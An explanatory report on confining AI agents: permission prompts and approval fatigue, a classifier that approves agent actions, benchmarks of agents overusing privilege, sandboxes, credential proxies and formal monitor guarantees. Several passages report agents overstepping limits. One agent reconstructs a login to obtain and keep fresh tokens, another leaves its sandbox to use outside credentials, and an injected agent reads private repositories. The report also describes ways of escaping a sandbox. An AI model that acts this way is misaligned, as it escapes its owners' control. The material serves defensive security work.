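In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than most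 developers, so the exact percentages may differ in ordinary use.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

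Approval is therefore most useful when it is rare. Sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Progent's low share of expansions would also help, but only if users treat rare prompts differently from common ones. Shi and colleagues' tests can't show whether they do, because the approver in the main experiments accepted everything and the approver in the manual test knew the job was to review policies.

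### A classifier in the user's place

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model handles most approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to this classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval, or tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

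The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second pass reasons about the same information more carefully. Anthropic measured both wrong refusals and missed dangers:

| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases |
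|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorized, such as using a credential the agent found. Auto mode missed about 17% of the 52 overeager actions in the sample, but a sample this small is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The second pass removes nearly all the wrong refusals but more than doubles the number of missed actions. Anthropic could accept this because it wanted to replace a mode with no checks.

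In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier allowed a dangerous action, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. A wrong refusal usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

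In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that the testers stopped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

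In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when there were no permission checks. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about how well the classifier works.

Anthropic designed and published these comparisons for its own product, and the main one measures auto mode against people who had mostly stopped reading. It doesn't show that a classifier is better than an attentive expert, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The classifier is part of the boundary because it runs outside the agent and can refuse its calls. But it relies on a language model's judgment instead of a precise rule, so nobody can state in advance exactly which calls it will block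 or prove that it will block a particular one.

### The agent's own choice of tool

Within the boundary, the agent still decides which of the permitted tools to use. In ToolPrivBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, six of eleven models often used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Most models were more likely to use administrator access or skip a validation step than to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than the user had asked for. Qwen3-8B, for instance, used a tool that bypassed safeguards in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered one, and a tool with too wide a reach in 37.4%.

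In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without the benchmark's temporary faults to measure how much of this behavior the faults cause. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios without the faults, but used one too early in 56.6% of scenarios with them. An unreliable service can thus lead an agent to use more privilege than it otherwise would, even without an attacker.

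General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from using more privilege than they need. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut Ministral-8B's harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the share of scenarios in which the model used too much privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to choose the less privileged tool for a harmless one.

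Yang and colleagues then trained three small models for the second skill. They first showed the models examples of good reasoning, in which an agent compares the permissions behind each tool and distinguishes a temporary fault from a real limitation. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the highest reward for finishing the task with ordinary tools and the heaviest penalty for choosing a powerful tool before trying any ordinary ones. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used too much privilege dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%. The models' scores on general tests changed little.

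### Postponing the powerful tool

Labels are much cheaper than training, but much of the reduction that Parkinson and colleagues achieved with their privilege notes was only a delay. The benchmark stops counting a powerful tool as over-privileged once the agent has tried every ordinary tool once. Yet each ordinary tool works on the second attempt, so the agent never needs the powerful one. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted powerful tools used at any point, and scenarios completed without them. For Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest reduction, the results were:

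| What the model received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The notes alone halved early use and hardly changed anything else. In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without notes, it tried one ordinary tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With notes, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful tool. When it also had the instruction, it retried its first call, and the retry succeeded. The instruction advised the agent to retry at the same level of privilege, which probably explains much of the difference.

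The content of the notes mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced them with notes about response times in the same format, early use of powerful tools did not fall significantly for any of the eight models, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. The original notes kept most of their effect on the two models tested even when random numbers replaced 30% of the costs.

Low rates can also come from agents that give up. With nothing extra added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. This is good for security, but a user who wanted the job done may well switch to a less cautious agent. The rates also depend on the test conditions. Llama-3.1-8B used too much privilege in 55.9% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, but in 12.9% when Parkinson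 and colleagues repeated them with the tools in a different order and different software running the model.

### Charging the agent for its permissions

Three of the same researchers, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent start with a small baseline of permissions and lease others when it needs them. The owner decides in advance which permissions the agent may lease. Each lease expires, and to discourage excess privilege, it uses up a slowly refilling budget for as long as it lasts. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and return it early. If the budget reaches zero, the software that issues credentials withdraws every permission above the baseline.

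The cost per minute is

s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers all borrowed permissions. The weight w reflects what a permission allows, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a combination of three conditions that the agent must never meet together: it has read untrusted content, it has had access to sensitive data, and it can send information out or change something. When one condition holds, s is 1.5, and when two hold, it is 3. The issuing software refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever budget remains. A condition continues to count after the lease ends, because the agent may still have private data in its context.

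In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted, and has to repair a program. Borrowing permission to read the program's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to write to the public code gives the agent a way to send information out, so s rises to 3 and the rate becomes 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent borrows read access first, adds write access after six minutes and returns both six minutes later, which uses 93 units in total. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

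Their second example is an attack in which one of the bug reports tells the agent to collect and publish its owner's private code. The agent obeys. It borrows access to one private repository after another, using more of its budget each time, until the budget blocks the ninth request. Its attempts to publish fail because they would complete the forbidden combination, but it still holds read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since a leak can take seconds. For any permission whose misuse can't be undone, they recommend an absolute ban or individual approval.

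The budget guarantees a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's behavior. The limit applies to the weight of each borrowed permission times the minutes the agent holds it, summed over all borrowed permissions. Over any period, this total can't exceed the opening budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. In the example, the budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the total for an hour can't exceed 900 without the owner's approval. The guarantee assumes that every credential the agent can reach comes from the issuing software, and that this software can withdraw each one promptly. Parkinson and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most demanding, because a tool may hold credentials that never pass through the issuing software.

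Nobody has yet tested the proposal with real agents, and the figures in both examples come from a short simulation. It is also unclear whether agents will economize, since in the experiment with privilege notes, the notes mostly changed the order in which agents tried their tools. A budget could have a stronger effect than notes, because an agent that spends too much can't finish its task.

### Using the rates

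The newest models overstep much less often in at least one test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). ToolPrivBench measures a different behavior in different models, so its percentages aren't comparable with these. Still, the drop suggests that old figures for an agent's tendencies don't reliably predict how its successors will behave.

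Rates like these are useful for choosing a model and for estimating how often a boundary will have to block an action. They can also justify asking the user less often about actions that are easy to reverse, but not giving an agent credentials it doesn't need. A rate of 3.1% is about one scenario in 32, averaged over situations the testers chose, and an attacker can pick worse ones. The test also needed a weakened sandbox, since the model could only use outside credentials if it could reach them.

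## Enforcing the limits outside the model

MiniScope, Progent and auto mode check a tool call before it runs. This is not enough for a shell command, because the command can start other programs, which may open files and contact servers not named in the call. Developers therefore put further checks between the model and the outside world. Each check has access to different information and depends on different software being correct.

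Suppose Alice asks a coding agent to fix a bug and publish the fix. After editing the code, the agent asks to run the shell command `git push`, which uploads the change to her company's repository on GitHub. Software can stop the push at six places, though few products use all of them: a tool gateway, a process sandbox, a container, a virtual machine, a network proxy and GitHub itself.

### The tool gateway

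A tool gateway receives the agent's structured requests and forwards the ones its policy allows. *Agent Safety is a Box*, by the engineer Marc Brooker, describes how Amazon Web Services does this for agents in the cloud. Each agent session runs in an isolated environment, and network rules block every packet that isn't addressed to the gateway. One of Brooker's example policies allows a refund only if the account is "refund-agent" and the amount is under $500. A prompt injection can't change this rule, because the gateway applies it outside the agent. The rule applies to each call separately, though, so on its own it would allow any number of $499 refunds.

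A gateway can also apply limits that the service behind it can't. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarize issues from one engineering project but holds a credential for many. The service accepts requests for any of them, but the gateway can refuse requests for every project except the one the agent needs. It can also remove confidential fields from the response before the model reads it.

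Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway on four models with simulated versions of the business services Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the gateway cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of trials that were both useful and free of leaks rose by about 22 percentage points, which means much of the lost work had involved a leak.

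The gateway must have a correct description of what each call does. This is simple for a refund tool, but for `git push` the gateway receives a line of text, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Claude Code, for example, lets users write rules for particular commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule for `docker` doesn't match a script that runs `docker` internally. The gateway also relies on the surrounding platform to identify the agent correctly and to block every other route to the tools.

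### The operating system and the virtual machine

If the gateway allows the command, the operating system starts it in a process sandbox, which is a set of restrictions on a program and every program it starts. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Whenever `git` tries to open a file or make a connection, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the attempt against the restrictions. The wording of the command no longer matters, since the kernel has the actual file path. But the kernel has no information about the task, so it can't check whether Alice wanted that file changed.

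File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private login keys, while an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access. Both limits rely on the kernel, which the sandboxed program shares with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape the sandbox.

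A container gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and the network, but normally shares the host's kernel. gVisor reduces the container's dependence on that kernel. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and intercepts the container's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, for example. gVisor handles most of these itself, so malicious code would first have to defeat gVisor and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. The trusted base now includes gVisor and the container's configuration. A container won't protect Alice's passwords if somebody has shared the folder that holds them with the container.

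A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. Code that takes over the system inside the VM, called the guest, can still reach only the simulated devices and any folders the host shares. The hypervisor handles those devices' traffic but generally has no record of which program in the guest produced it, so it is the wrong place to enforce a rule about `git`. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* cautions that VMs aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and the device simulation code.

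### The network proxy and the service

The upload now has to leave the machine. A network proxy outside the sandbox receives the outgoing traffic and forwards it only to approved domains. Since the connection to GitHub is encrypted, the proxy can normally read only the site's name. It can't check which repository the upload is for or what the upload contains. The name may also be false, because the client supplies it. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, but every program in the sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificate.

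The proxy works only if the sandbox blocks direct connections, since some programs ignore proxy settings. The proxy's code also needs scrutiny. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and other standard components in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself.

Finally, GitHub checks the credential sent with the upload. It does this whichever route the request took, and it has the definitive record of who may write to each repository. Brooker adds that cloud services are generally designed for hostile clients and limit their access strictly. However, GitHub receives the same credential whether Alice or her agent is pushing, and has no information about the task. If the credential covers all of Alice's repositories, GitHub will accept an upload to any of them.

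### Using a credential without holding it

`git` needs a credential to reach GitHub, but any code in the sandbox could steal one stored there. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers keeps the real GitHub token outside the sandbox, so an attacker who copies everything inside doesn't get it. Inside the sandbox, `git` has a substitute credential that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks this credential and inspects the upload, for instance to confirm that it goes to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

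Microsoft applies a stricter version in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) explain that programs such as `git` request a credential as usual but receive a meaningless handle. The handle is valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and expires after a single use. The proxy exchanges it for a short-lived credential as the request leaves.

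Microsoft's documentation is less consistent about credential handling. In one passage, the proxy attaches the credential, so tool code never handles it. In another, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process inside the sandbox, where other code might be able to read it during the call.

Hiding the credential prevents theft but not misuse, since the agent can still make any request that the proxy will complete. It also doesn't protect secrets that arrive as data. A legitimate command can return a password from a configuration file, which puts the password in the sandbox and possibly in the model's context. Mehta and Agarwal say that Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

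### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its model in three products. The chat service claude.ai can run code the model writes, Claude Code is for software developers, and Cowork does general office work on the user's computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
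| What code can reach | Temporary files for one session | Reads most files, writes in the project folder, no network by default | The folder the user selects and a settings folder |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Shell commands that need an exception | Nothing |
| Start-up | Starting a container | Very fast | Starting a full VM |

On claude.ai, the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and separates customers from one another, because the code has no access to the user's machine. Claude Code needs that access because developers use it to change local files and run local programs. Originally, it could read without asking but needed approval for every write, shell command or network request. Users approved nearly every prompt, so Anthropic added the process sandbox to let the agent work freely within fixed limits.

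Anthropic first reported in October 2025 that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Cowork's users are less likely to be programmers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge shell commands, so the VM sets a limit that doesn't depend on their judgment. The user chooses which folder the VM can reach, and can make it read-only or allow changes but not deletion. Credentials stay in the host computer's keychain. For each session, the VM receives a token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own access. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel and would survive even if the agent took full control of the VM.

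In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply it, and a persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork removed this weakness by running the agent loop inside the VM, with no outside process that could grant an exception. However, any failure during VM startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop out of the VM so that Claude can still reply and help the user fix the problem, but kept code execution inside.

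Anthropic considers the security effect minimal when the program that runs the loop moves out of the VM, because the VM still limits the files and network that the agent's code can reach. The move enlarged the trusted base, however, since that program now runs on the user's own system. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM because they were hard to audit there, they broke when the VM was updated, and some needed to communicate with databases or other programs on the host. The VM no longer limits these servers, which now run like any other software the user installs.

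### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft also separated the loop from the code, after a test in which the agent gave itself a credential. The first version of Azure SRE Agent ran everything on one machine. When the agent's GitHub token expired, the agent, without being attacked, read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later. The failed assumption was that only the controlling program could obtain credentials.

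The loop now runs in one environment, while the tools and any code the model writes run in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own microVM, where it can inspect files and start programs, but it can communicate with the loop only through a narrow interface. The controlling program, the policy and the credentials stay outside the microVM, and the network blocks every destination that the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

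Several people share one Azure SRE Agent, which creates the risk of a confused deputy. A user with few permissions might get the agent to act with a colleague's permissions, or plant an instruction in its memory that takes effect in the colleague's next session. Microsoft therefore uses the requester's role to determine, before the model starts reasoning, which tools are present, which memory the agent can read or write, and which credentials the proxy may attach.

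Approval is the least settled part of the design. When Mehta and Agarwal described it, the agent could read without approval, needed a person's approval for every change, and could not delete anything. Microsoft was building a separate check that would score each action by its type, target and supporting evidence, so that low-risk changes could proceed without a person's approval.

### Deriving limits from a tool's code

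A single sandbox around all of an agent's tools has to allow whatever any of them needs. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a tool that writes text to a file but also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention. A prototype from Brown University works out limits for each tool from its code.

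The prototype analyzes the code before the tool runs and lists every kind of effect the tool could have, in this case writing files and sending data. This list is enough to reject the tool if the user's policy forbids network access, but not to decide whether a write will stay inside the project folder, because the path arrives only with the call. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox, which compares the actual path or address with limits sent for that call. The prototype then analyzes the code again to confirm that the developer has wrapped every such operation and that nothing in the tool can alter the limits.

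Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. The prototype allowed all the harmless versions and blocked all the harmful ones. The code analysis alone wrongly blocked one harmless version. A fixed sandbox around the whole tool server also wrongly blocked one harmless version, and it blocked only one of the harmful ones.

With only six cases, the test shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. The experimenters also supplied the right policy for each case. The prototype handles only tools written in the programming language Rust, and developers have to modify those tools to work with it. A complete version would also need proof from the server's hardware that the server is running the code that the analysis covered.

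### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

These designs differ in where they run the agent loop. Cowork and Azure SRE Agent run it outside the sandbox, while Anthropic's deployment guide places all of Claude Code inside one. Either arrangement can work as long as the agent can't change the software that enforces its limits or that software's settings. Mehta and Agarwal point out that if a check runs in the same environment as the agent's code, the agent can read, modify or shut down the check.

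Many agents break this rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. All four controlled access to files with the same privileges they used to process input. An attacker who takes over the part that reads messages may therefore also control the part that is supposed to restrict file access.

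An agent might also escape its sandbox through settings files. A coding agent needs to write in the project folder, which may contain files that Claude Code reads when it next starts. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that a sandboxed session able to write such files could install commands that later run without a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox software automatically blocks writes to several of these files, but users have to protect the others themselves. On Linux, the software lists the protected files once, at launch, so it misses any that the session creates later. A project, including a downloaded one, can't use its own settings to turn off Claude Code's file restrictions.

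Claude Code also deliberately lets the agent ask to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user, the auto mode classifier or an existing rule decides, depending on the settings, but in the mode that bypasses permissions the command runs without approval. Users can disable these retries. The sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Organizations that rely on the sandbox can make Claude Code stop instead.

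### Delays, lost functions and blind spots

Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and aims for a process sandbox that starts in under 10. Firecracker, a widely used microVM, can itself start in less than 125 milliseconds, but *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to fetching the software packages and data that the code needs. According to *SpecBox* (2026), preparing a sandbox can add seconds to a tool call, and agents usually start preparing it only after the model has finished writing the call. SpecBox predicts which sandbox the agent will need and starts it while the model is still writing.

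Separating the loop from the sandbox can also save time. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, every session used to wait for a container, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that after the loop moved out of the container, the median wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60%, and the wait for the slowest 5% of sessions fell by over 90%.

How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the agent's work. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible beside the 500–3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. Reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer. But according to Anthropic's deployment guide, programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor. A coding agent that builds large programs may therefore slow down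 much more than one that answers questions about patients.

Some limits remove functions altogether. On claude.ai, the agent has no lasting workspace. Azure SRE Agent comes with more than 700 Python packages but can't install arbitrary others. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists `docker`, which many developers use to run containers, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox and suggests running it outside. Doing so makes `docker` usable again but frees it from the sandbox's limits, and it is a powerful program to exempt.

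Isolation also hides the agent's activity from security teams. Many companies install software on staff computers to detect suspicious behavior, but that software registers Cowork's VM as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Azure SRE Agent gives the security team a record of every call out of the sandbox, including its address, duration and result.

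## Stating what a sandbox guarantees

Claude Code's sandbox lets code read most files on a user's machine, while Cowork's virtual machine exposes little more than the folder the user selects. Both agents are "sandboxed", so the word alone is too vague to check. A complete claim specifies the adversary, the events it covers, the policy those events must obey, the assumptions behind it and the strength of the evidence.

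*Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for authorizing agents' tool calls, comes close to supplying all of these. The adversary can plant instructions in documents, messages and tool results, and the agent may deliberately propose forbidden calls. The events are tool calls, which a monitor checks one at a time. The policy is the set of rules that the application installs for the user's task, and the agent can't change those rules or issue approvals. The main assumptions are that tools have only the effects the application declared and that nobody tampers with the monitor. The evidence is a set of proofs about the monitor's core functions, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The claim also covers calls that the monitor allows but that then fail, which still count against the agent's quota.

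Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, divided the work of establishing a security guarantee into four stages: find out what security a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. They also insisted on keeping the policy separate from the model of the system. Software would satisfy a policy that only described its behavior, however bad that behavior was.

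### MiniScope's security game

Zhu and colleagues state MiniScope's guarantee as a game in which a challenger plays the user and an adversary tries to make the agent exceed its permissions.

1. The challenger picks the services, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, along with the specifications of which scopes authorize which methods.
2. The adversary picks the language model and the contents of every service. The contents can be anything that valid API calls could have produced, so Alice's inbox may hold any email a stranger could have sent her.
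3. The challenger uses the agent through MiniScope for a number of rounds. This produces a trace, which records Alice's prompt, her decision on permissions and the calls that the services executed at each step.

Let ρ<sub>0</sub> be the permissions in force at the start and d<sub>j</sub> Alice's decision at step j. The permissions at step j are then

ρ<sub>j</sub> = d<sub>j</sub>(… d<sub>2</sub>(d<sub>1</sub>(ρ<sub>0</sub>)))

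and MiniScope is secure if, at every step j, ρ<sub>j</sub> authorizes every call that ran.

The adversary picks the model, so the guarantee has to hold for a model trained to betray Alice as well as for one that makes mistakes. Calls that MiniScope or the service rejects don't count as violations. An agent could guess a valid credential, but Zhu and colleagues treat that probability as negligible.

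The definition doesn't cover misuse of permissions that Alice has granted. MiniScope still meets it if she grants full access to Gmail and an injected instruction then leads the agent to delete her mail, or if the agent sends a permitted email to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues place both kinds of attack out of scope. They also assume that Alice's decisions are sound and that each service follows its specification. If a service doesn't, the guarantee fails for that service but still holds for the others.

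The game doesn't test for least privilege either. A version of MiniScope that had no solver and always asked Alice for full access would be just as secure by this definition.

### Two guarantees that a monitor can enforce

Suppose Alice wants three guarantees:

- **Deletion:** no delete call runs without permission.
- **Silence:** the agent sends no external message after it has read the inbox.
- **Secrecy:** nothing the agent sends outside depends on the inbox's contents.

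A single trace shows whether a run broke the deletion or silence guarantee. Each guarantee forbids a bad event that becomes visible after finitely many steps and that no later step can undo. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Formally, let P be the set of traces that obey the rule. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning *m* such that no trace starting with *m* belongs to P. A safety property in this technical sense may still permit a good deal of harm.

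Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that works by watching a run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information except the steps so far. It can't compare the run with others that might have happened, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It can't foresee later steps, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that the agent will make up for it. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

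Schneider's example is almost identical to the silence guarantee. It forbids a program to send messages after reading a file, and a monitor can enforce it with two states, stored in one bit of memory. In Alice's case, the monitor starts in the "unread" state, which allows every call. The first call that reads the inbox moves it to the "read" state, which has no transition for sending. If the agent reads Thursday's invitation, creates the event and then tries to email a stranger, the monitor stops it at the third call. An agent's boundary would normally return an error instead of ending the run, but Schneider considers the difference immaterial for this result.

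For deletion, the monitor keeps the current set of permissions as its state and updates it whenever Alice grants or withdraws one. More generally, Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules based on a program's history belong to the enforceable class.

Removing possible runs never breaks a safety property. A gateway and a network proxy that each enforce one rule therefore enforce both rules when used together. But a monitor that blocks everything also satisfies the deletion and silence guarantees. The requirement that every invitation eventually reaches Alice's calendar is not a safety property, because an unfinished run might still add the missing event. No monitor of this kind can enforce that requirement, so a safety guarantee needs a separate measure of whether the agent remains useful.

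Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. "Alice never waits more than 60 seconds for an answer" is a safety property because a 61-second wait violates it in finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A monitor cannot prevent this violation by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing while Alice waits.

The silence guarantee also depends on what counts as sending. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the rule must include them all. For Alice's agent, creating a calendar event with guests may email each of them, and opening a web address can deliver text to whoever runs the site. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules spanning several calls rely on a record of earlier calls and results, and that an attacker may be able to write part of that record.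 If the monitor took a list of Alice's colleagues from an email, a stranger could add himself to the list and no longer count as external.

### A guarantee that compares runs

Suppose the agent reads a dinner invitation in Alice's mail and then tells a stranger that she is busy on Thursday. This trace alone doesn't show whether the agent has broken the secrecy guarantee. The message reveals nothing about her mail if the agent would have sent it whatever the inbox contained, but it does reveal something if the agent would have written "free" without the invitation. Deciding between these cases requires a second run with a different inbox.

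Goguen and Meseguer made this comparison precise with a condition they called noninterference. Let *w* be any sequence of commands by users, and let w<sub>u</sub> be what user *u* sees after it. Let P<sub>G</sub>(w) be the same sequence with every command by the group G deleted. G does not interfere with *u* if, for every *w*,

w<sub>u</sub> = P<sub>G</sub>(w)<sub>u</sub>

For Alice, G could be everyone who sends her mail, with each delivery to her inbox as a command, and *u* could be an outsider who receives messages from the agent. Erasing every delivery from the history would then have to leave the messages the outsider sees unchanged.

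*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such rules. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of the system's traces is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, and a system satisfies it if the complete set of its traces is one of those sets. The rule can therefore relate one run to another. For example, observational determinism, a version of secrecy, requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same, so it takes a pair of traces to show a violation.

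A proof can handle such pairs even though a monitor that stops runs can't. Clarkson and Schneider show that if two finite traces are always enough to expose a violation, one can treat two copies of the system as one larger system and prove an ordinary safety property of it. For Alice, the copies would have different inboxes, and the property would be that their outgoing messages never differ.

This requires an accurate description of both copies, which is hard to obtain when a language model chooses the calls. The model may also respond differently to the same inbox from one run to the next, so a fair comparison uses the probabilities of messages instead of the messages themselves. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defense at the tool boundary, uses this probabilistic form of noninterference as a yardstick but doesn't claim to achieve it. It notes that a tool's code doesn't necessarily describe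 how the agent chooses the tool's inputs.

Developers can avoid the comparison by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow do this. The silence guarantee would work for Alice, because if the agent starts with no knowledge of her inbox and can't send anything after reading it, its messages can't depend on the contents. But the monitor would also block harmless messages, such as a fixed note that Alice is running late. Even the secrecy guarantee is too strict for many tasks, such as accepting the dinner invitation. Information-flow systems instead track where data came from and allow chosen exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for one such system. The theorem covers plans written by a compromised model, provided the plans don't mark untrusted data as trusted.

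Tightening a sandbox can also weaken some forms of secrecy. Suppose an agent answers a stranger "yes" or "no" at random, whatever is in the inbox. A developer then adds a rule that blocks "no" whenever the inbox contains an invitation. Every remaining run was possible before, but a stranger who gets a "no" can now infer that there is no invitation. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Removing the first two options leaves a system that always reveals the secret. Observational determinism doesn't have this problem, because removing runs can't create a new pair of runs that differ. The definition of secrecy chosen therefore affects which later changes to the sandbox are safe.

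### Whether a permission can spread

The deletion guarantee refers to permissions, which may change during a run, so Alice might want to know in advance whether the agent could ever obtain permission to delete. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every access-control system.

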